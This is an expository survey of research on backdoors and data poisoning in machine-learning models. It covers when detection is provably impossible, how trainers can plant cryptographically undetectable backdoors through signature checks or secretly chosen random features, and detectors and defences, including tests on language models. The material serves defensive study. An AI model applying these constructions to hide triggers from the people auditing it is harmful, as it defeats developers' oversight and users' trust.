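Suppose a training set contains 300 real photographs of cats in hats. The cats' owners might have dressed them up for fun, or an attacker might have taken the same photographs to plant a backdoor. The files and labels are identical in both cases, so if the developer trains with the same random numbers, the weights, losses, gradients, activations and measures of uncertainty are identical too. A detector that uses only these signals must give the same result in both cases. If it flags 1% of the photographs,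 that is its false-positive rate in the innocent case and its true-positive rate in the malicious one.

An attacker may not need to add anything to the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make an ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball". They also cite earlier work in which antlers pushed CIFAR-10 classifiers towards predicting "deer". Nobody planted these shortcuts, but an attacker can use them in the same way as a backdoor.

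*Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (2026) proves a version of this argument for systems that learn to control a machine from recordings of its behaviour. An attacker can alter one machine's recordings so that they exactly match the unaltered recordings of a different machine. A detector that accepts the clean recordings must then accept the poisoned ones too. To tell them apart, the defender needs an additional assumption, such as that the attacker left a sufficiently long stretch of the recording untouched.

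The argument is much weaker for the patched dogs labelled "cat". Identical data would still produce identical signals, but it is hard to imagine an innocent process that gives hundreds of dog photographs the same patch and the same wrong label. Records of where the photographs came from can also distinguish an innocent history from a malicious one, because they contain information that the photographs don't.

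### When the defender knows what clean data looks like

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) gives the defender much more information. The defender has the training set and knows the exact probability of every possible clean example, but doesn't know how the attacker chooses poison. The defender only has to decide whether the dataset contains any poison.

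The theorem allows every attack whose distribution differs from the clean one by a total variation distance of at least 1 − β. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If β is above zero and there are infinitely many possible examples, then for every detector there is some clean distribution and some attack against which it does no better than guessing. If the number of possible examples is finite, |X|, a detector with an error probability of at most α needs a training set of size

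N ≥ √(L² / 4 + (β|X| − 1) × L) − L / 2, where L = log(1 / 2α)

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, so there are 256³⁰⁷² possible images. For ordinary values of α and β, the minimum training set size has about 3,700 digits.

Suppose clean photographs are equally likely to be any of a trillion pictures, and an attacker draws only from a secret tenth of them. Every poisoned photograph is then also a normal clean one, so the only clue is that the attacker's pictures start to repeat sooner. Even if the whole training set is poisoned, repeats are unlikely until it contains hundreds of thousands of pictures.

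That example also shows that the theorem is limited, because it doesn't require the poison to do any harm. A classifier trained on a random tenth of all ordinary photographs would probably work well. Pichler and colleagues do construct backdoor attacks against a family of detectors in a toy problem, but they stress that detection can still work in specific scenarios. If the defender also knows the attacker's distribution, detection becomes a standard statistical test with a known best solution.

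### Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every detector needs an assumption about the data or the attack, and they propose one that depends on the attack's success. They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set, where strength means how much one more example with the feature changes the model's output on other examples that have it:

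strength at k = average output after training on k + 1 such examples − average output after training on k

The output here is the margin for the given label. Suppose adding one patched dog labelled "cat" to 100 others raises the average margin on further patched dogs from 1.00 to 1.05. Suppose also that adding one cat in a hat to 100 others raises the margin on further cats in hats from 2.00 to 2.01. The patch would then be five times as strong as the hat, because it raises the margin by 0.05 rather than 0.01.

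A model trained without poison should rarely classify a dog with the trigger patch as a "cat", while a successfully backdoored model usually does. So at some point between no poison and a successful attack, adding more poisoned examples must have a large effect. If some natural feature has an even stronger effect, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to flag the planted feature instead.

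To measure strength without knowing the trigger, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. For each image, they fitted a linear formula, called a datamodel, that predicts the network's margin on that image based on which training images were present. Its weights estimate how much each training image raises that margin. Poisoned images raise one another's margins a great deal, so the detector looks for a group with unusually large weights between its members, after correcting for images that raise all margins.

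They prove that the best-scoring group is exactly the set of images containing the trigger if

δ > 2 × p × C × √ε × n^(1/4)

Here p is the number of images containing the trigger, δ is how much stronger the trigger is than any other feature found in p images, n is the size of the training set, ε is an upper bound on the datamodels' average squared error, and C is a constant. The defender must also know p. Finding the best group is computationally intractable in general, so the practical detector uses an approximation that the proof doesn't cover. It tries several values of p, runs an approximate search 1,000 times for each, and scores images by how often they appear in the results.

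It still worked well in eight tests with 1.5% to 10% poison, half of them clean-label, with AUROCs from 0.74 to 0.96. After Khaddaj and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 10% of images (20% in one test) and retrained, the networks classified at least 83% of triggered images correctly, compared with 11% to 76% before. Accuracy on clean images fell by about 2 to 3 percentage points.

In one of the tests with 5% poison, however, the assumption initially failed. Half the training set contained so much poison that adding more made no difference, so the measured strength of the trigger was almost zero. Training on random 30% subsets instead fixed this. But Khaddaj and colleagues found the problem by measuring the strength of a trigger they had planted themselves, which a real defender couldn't do.

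### Backdoors planted by whoever trains the model

A company that hires someone else to train its model faces a stronger attacker. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

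Their first construction works on any classifier. The attacker adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature for the rest, and changes the classifier's output if it is. Only someone with the secret key can produce such signatures. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), nobody without the key can efficiently find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ. Someone who can only query the model therefore can't detect the backdoor, but someone who inspects the weights might notice the signature checker.

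The second construction remains undetectable even to a defender who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer of random Fourier features:

feature i = cos(2π × (gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

where x is the input, and gᵢ and bᵢ are random numbers that stay fixed while training adjusts the output weights. The malicious trainer chooses each gᵢ so that its product with a secret key, s, is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding s to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a period, which turns 0.81 into −0.81. All the features change sign, so their weighted sum does too, and the classifier reverses its answer.

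Without the key, the gᵢ look like ordinary random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any efficient test that could tell them apart could also be used to solve certain lattice problems, which cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. They prove a similar result for a more common type of network, with one hidden layer of ReLU units, if it is hard to find a small, densely connected group of nodes hidden in a large random graph.

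The training data in the second construction is clean, so there are no poisoned examples to find. The attacker tampers only with the random number generator. Someone who only supplies data can't do this. They can affect the weights only through what ordinary training learns from their examples, which the defender can inspect. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors made by data poisoning would probably not be undetectable in their sense, given the success of spectral signatures.

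Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) note in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the key in the 2022 lattice construction gives its owner no real advantage, because anyone can efficiently find changes to the input that work at least as well. Their own construction covers deep networks and gives the trainer a secret change, z, for which the inputs x and x + z produce nearly the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the secret can efficiently find such a pair of inputs. The distributions of honest and backdoored models are so close that even a defender with unlimited computing time could hardly tell them apart.

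The conditions are restrictive. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must roughly preserve distances, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range. Honestly trained networks of this type also contain such pairs, so the trainer's advantage is knowing one.

### A game between attacker and defender

Since some models can't be recognised as backdoored, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask whether a defender can at least recognise a triggered input when it arrives. They define a game for a class of functions that answer 0 or 1:

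1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from the class.
2. Chance picks an input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the class that gives a different answer on the trigger, but differs from the original on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, with equal probability, and must decide which.

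The attacker can choose the backdoored function directly, without any training. The only restriction is that the trigger is random, and the attacker doesn't know it when choosing the original function. Otherwise, the attacker could start with a function that gives an odd answer on one input and backdoor it by moving that odd answer to another input, so the two functions would look equally strange.

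How well a defender with unlimited time can do depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, the functions that answer 1 for every number above some cut-off and 0 otherwise have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single number either label, but with two numbers they can't label the smaller one 1 and the larger one 0. A class with a high VC dimension can fit many arbitrary patterns, which makes it easier to change one answer and leave the rest alone.

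Christiano and colleagues prove that the highest probability of winning that a defender can guarantee is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC dimension × ε))

as the VC dimension grows, where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". The defender's method is to collect labelled examples from the suspicious function, learn a new function from them and check whether it gives the same answer on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with fresh examples and takes a majority vote, much like the voting defences against poisoned data.

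Suppose the VC dimension is 10 and ε is 1 in 10,000. If each round uses 2,000 examples, the chance that a round includes an input where the backdoored function differs from the original is at most 20%. The learned functions therefore usually don't reproduce the backdoor, and with enough rounds the defender wins about 98.5% of the time.

This calculation is not very reassuring for large networks, because their VC dimension is enormous. The best general learning method also takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues consider efficient defenders separately. Here, a class of functions is efficiently learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, learn any function in the class to any desired accuracy from labelled examples, whatever the distribution of inputs. This is called PAC learning.

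| Class of functions | Time allowed | Conditions | Can the defender win almost every time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any class | Unlimited | ε shrinks faster than 1 / VC dimension | Yes, and only under this condition |
| Any efficiently learnable class | Polynomial | ε is below a polynomial limit | Yes |
| A special class built from random functions | Polynomial | Programs can consult a shared random function; ε is below a polynomial limit | Yes, although the class isn't efficiently learnable |
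| Decision trees of polynomial size | About one evaluation of the tree | All inputs are equally likely; ε is below a polynomial limit | Yes |
| Logic circuits of polynomial size | Polynomial | One-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist | No, barely better than guessing |

The polynomial limit depends on the input size and on how often the defender is allowed to lose. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs with the same behaviour it came from. An attacker can use it to hide a changed answer on a single input.

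The decision-tree defence examines how the function reaches its answer. A decision tree sends each input through a series of yes-or-no questions, and the defender rejects an input if its path is unusually long. Few random inputs take a long path, but if a backdoor affects very few inputs, any input that triggers it must take a long path in either the original tree or the backdoored one. This is a simple case of mechanistic anomaly detection. It doesn't extend easily to logical formulas, because an attacker can write a backdoored formula in which every step looks ordinary.

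Neural networks can imitate logic circuits, so the negative result rules out any efficient defence that works for every possible network. However, Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated construction. They add that access to the training process and data may help the defender, just as someone who knew the secret used to build the obfuscated function could easily find its trigger.

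### Can poisoned data plant a cryptographic lock?

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. This attacker wants to define the triggers by a secret rule that nobody else can work out, even from many examples.

Kaneko gives a short proof that this is impossible. If ordinary training can teach a model the rule from 1,000 labelled examples, a defender with 1,000 similar examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers just as well. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's own training fails too.

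The proof requires that the training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor must work, and that the model contains the whole rule. The attacker's model must also respond to triggers but not to everything else. The defender needs full access to the model, knowledge of the training procedure and labelled examples from the same distribution. The proof does not cover inputs optimised against a secret key, or attacks that alter the weights or the randomness of training.

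Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the model had to multiply each number by its own secret weight, add the results and check whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. The table gives balanced accuracy for the attacker and ordinary accuracy for the defender, both on new lists, after training with 10,000 triggers. Random guessing would score 50%.

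| Rule | Attacker's model | Defender's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sixteen secret weights | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models still scored 82% to 87% on their training lists, so they had memorised many examples without learning the rule.

In another test, the trigger was a set of up to ten strings that all had to appear together. Kaneko used an existing trigger-search method to propose likely triggers and labelled them by the backdoored model's response. When the trigger had eight strings or fewer, the defender could reconstruct the rule with at most 10,000 examples. With ten strings, most attempts failed because good examples were harder to obtain.

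Someone checking a training set may lack such examples too. Patched dogs and real cats are all labelled "cat", and nothing in the set marks which images contain a trigger. Kaneko's theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a defender can find the poison. But it does mean that once an incident supplies enough examples of the trigger, no cryptographic barrier prevents the defender from reconstructing the rule. The defender could then use the rule to search the training set.

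### What an attacker has to give up

Khaddaj and colleagues note that detectors relying on latent separability have failed against attackers who planned for them. Activation monitors, including the Mahalanobis detector that Keenan and colleagues tested, have also failed against such attackers.

Detectors are still useful despite these failures and the impossibility results, because an attacker who evades one may have to accept a weaker attack. An attacker who switches from patched dogs to cats in hats gives up both the false labels and the artificial trigger. Clean-label attacks of this kind typically need more poisoned examples, so a developer who checks where the data came from has more chances to notice them.

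*RPP* guarantees detection of a poisoned image if the trigger changes the pixels by more than a calculated amount and adding random noise to the triggered image makes the model less confident in the attacker's label. Smaller triggers can escape detection, but the paper reports that attacks using them rarely succeed under normal settings. In practice, the calculation uses an estimate from a calibration set, so the guarantee also depends on that estimate.

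In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that poison can have its intended effect only if the poisoned and clean data are statistically dependent. They use this to build a detector with a theoretical bound on its detection rate. The detector can help against poison that works, which Pichler and colleagues' theorem doesn't treat separately. But it can't reveal intent, because the innocent cats in hats would leave exactly the same statistical traces as the malicious ones.

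*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) proves, within its framework, that a backdoor attack exists if and only if the learning problem leaves spare capacity to memorise behaviour that never shows up on ordinary data. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) adds that an attacker can plant *k* backdoors at once if there is enough spare capacity to memorise *k* such behaviours. Removing that capacity would prevent the attack, but large networks can memorise a great deal, and a smaller model might lose useful abilities.

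A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. The 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues proposes averaging a model's answers over slightly altered copies of the input, which blocks triggers that make only small changes. An attacker who knows how large the alterations are can use a bigger trigger. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the true labels follow a sufficiently regular pattern, a defender can in some cases weaken or remove even undetectable backdoors without seeing the model's weights.

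Training methods that tolerate poison also have limits. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) considers problems where even the best function in a class may make mistakes. Suppose an attacker can corrupt a share η of the data, where η is less than 1 divided by the class's VC dimension, a measure of its flexibility. If the training set is large enough, then for every learning method there is a distribution on which poisoning causes extra errors. The lower bound on those errors grows with the square root of η × VC dimension, so a more flexible class of models raises the minimum worst-case damage a defender must prepare for.
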